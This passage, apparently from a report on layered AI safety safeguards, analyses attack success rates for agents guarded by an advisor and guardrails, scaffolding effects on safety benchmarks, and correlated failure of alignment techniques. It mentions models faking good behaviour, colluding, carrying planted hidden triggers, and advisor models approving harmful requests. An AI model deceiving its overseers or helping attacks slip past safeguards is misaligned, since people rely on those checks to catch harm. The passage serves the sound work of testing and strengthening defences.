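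The table gives attack success rates from about 72 sessions per condition. The interactions and their standard errors are calculated from those rates, treating sessions as independent.

| Model and scenario | Neither | Advisor only | Guardrails only | Both | Interaction (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, normal operation | 26.4% | 18.1% | 20.8% | 1.4% | +11.1 (8.5) points |
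| Claude Haiku 4.5, normal operation | 38.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 43.1% | −14.7 (11.3) points |
| GPT-5.4-mini, accident | 23.6% | 40.3% | 29.2% | 29.2% | +16.7 (10.8) points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, accident | 40.8% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 33.3% | +3.6 (11.4) points |

In normal operation with the advisor present, adding the guardrails lowered attack success by 16.7 points on GPT-5.4-mini and raised it by 9.8 points on Claude Haiku 4.5. The reduction is clear, but the increase has a standard error of about 8 points and could be due to chance. The data are good evidence that the guardrails' effect differs between the two models, but not that the guardrails make Haiku less safe.

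The evidence on the interactions is weaker, because none of the four is clearly different from zero. In normal operation, the two models' interactions have opposite signs, which would be consistent with the protections being synergistic on one model and redundant or conflicting on the other. The largest positive interaction is for GPT-5.4-mini in the accident, where attacks succeeded more often with both protections than with neither. It is positive because the advisor raised attack success by 16.7 points without the guardrails and made no difference with them.

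Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between models. First, the guardrails act on structured messages, such as formal requests for an action, and agents running on Haiku may put more of their harmful decisions into ordinary prose. Second, changing the model also changed the advisor, which is one of the safeguards. In the session logs, the advisor running on Haiku approved many requests that the GPT version vetoed.

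The attacker generated new attacks for each model in this experiment, so the differences between models partly reflect chance variation in the attacks. Across all conditions, attacks succeeded in 23.7% of sessions with GPT-5.4-mini and 37.5% with Haiku. When the researchers replayed 149 recorded sessions against both models, the rates were 11.4% for GPT-5.4-mini and 8.7% for Haiku, and the large gap disappeared. The replayed sessions had a different mix of conditions, so using the same attacks may not be the only reason.

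They also replayed the 149 sessions against two other models. Fifty sessions succeeded against at least one of the four models and none succeeded against all four, which the researchers describe as nearly disjoint vulnerabilities. If the models failed independently at their measured rates, we would expect about 55 sessions to succeed against at least one model and none to succeed against all four. An attack's success on one model therefore does little to predict whether it works on another, and attacks collected on one model may be a poor test of the same safeguards on the next.

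### Opposite effects can cancel in an average

A much larger study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), shows how averaging can hide differences between models. Gringras collected 62,808 responses from six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without three kinds of scaffold, and analysed 60,112 of them. The study had no attacker, and most of the scaffolds weren't designed as safeguards.

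The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, has the model answer them separately and then combines the answers. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinions, the scaffold lowered the share of independent answers by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 points for Llama 4. Across the five models tested, the share rose by an average of 0.4 points.

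The scaffold closest to a safeguard adds a critic, which checks the model's first answer for unsafe, biased or false content. On average, the critic lowered measured safety by 0.8 points, which is within the 2-point margin Gringras set in advance for treating two conditions as equivalent. For individual models, the change ranged from −3.9 to +3.8 points. The effect also varied by task. The critic raised accuracy on a test of common misconceptions from 83.5% to 87.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the text gave enough information to answer.

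Some of the effect of map-reduce came from how the benchmarks measure safety. Splitting a multiple-choice question usually removed the answer options from the parts. On two other benchmarks, putting the options back recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models but none for Llama 4. A score can therefore change because the scaffold altered the test rather than the model's behaviour in use.

Interactions with opposite signs can cancel in the same way when averaged across models. In the control room's normal scenario, interactions of +11.1 and −14.7 points average −1.8, which makes the two safeguards look nearly additive. Researchers should therefore report each model's interaction before averaging.

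### Do alignment techniques fail under the same conditions?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the problem of correlated failure for alignment techniques, which are meant to make the model itself safe. Suppose ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, and one working technique is enough to prevent a catastrophe. If they fail independently, the probability that all ten fail is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 0.1, so nine of the ten add no protection.

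To judge which case is closer to reality, they compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI capabilities, a model that learns early to fake good behaviour, collusion between AI systems, and tasks where checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. Three techniques fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements. According to their table, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Six of the seven are vulnerable if a model generalises dangerously from its safety training.

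But debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, has mostly different weaknesses from representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining the two. They also argue more generally that a technique with weaknesses few others share can deserve priority over a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

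They based their comparison on published literature and their own reasoning, not on experiments, and they call it exploratory. Their text and table are also inconsistent about iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems. The text says it may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as safe from both.

A bigger problem is that the table records whether a condition creates a non-negligible chance of failure, not how large that chance is. Suppose a shared condition occurs 5% of the time. The table would look the same whether the condition always defeats every technique or each technique independently has a 50% chance of surviving it. In the first case, all ten fail together at least 5% of the time. In the second, the condition defeats all ten with probability 0.05 × 0.5^10, about 1 in 20,000.

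The argument also depends on the techniques being redundant. Suppose instead that a system is safe only when all ten work, and each fails 10% of the time. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9^10 = 65% if failures are independent but only 10% if they are perfectly correlated, so correlation lowers the risk. We therefore need to know how techniques combine before we can say whether shared failure conditions increase the risk.

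An experiment could settle parts of this by creating one of the conditions on purpose, applying each technique alone and in combination, and counting joint failures. In a similar experiment, Hubinger and colleagues (2024), whom Dung and Mai cite, planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model and found that several standard training methods together could fail to remove it. A fuller test would also need repeated runs without any technique, to control for cases that are simply hard. Testing every combination of seven techniques would be expensive because it means training 128 versions of a model, and some techniques may be incompatible. Researchers also can't yet stage some conditions, such as an extreme jump in capabilities.

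### Which conditions to vary first

An operator usually knows which model and tasks the safeguards will protect but not who will attack them, so testers should vary the attacker first. They should run a new search for attacks against each of the four systems in a two-safeguard test, with equal effort, and repeat this with at least one different kind of attacker. They should also repeat each search from a fresh start to see how much the result varies by chance.

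A synergy measured with one model may not hold for another, including any model that runs inside a safeguard. An operator who switches models should measure all four systems again, because the full stack's attack success rate can stay the same even when each safeguard's contribution changes. Synergy may also differ between tasks, so the operator should report separate results for each type of harm and for normal and abnormal operation. Changing a threshold or the order of the safeguards also creates a new stack, which needs its own test.

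Comparing two interactions takes more data than measuring one, because the uncertainty comes from eight attack success rates instead of four. In the control room's normal scenario, the two models' interactions differ by 25.8 points, with a standard error of about 14. The researchers would have needed about 170 sessions per condition, instead of 72, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the 5% significance level.
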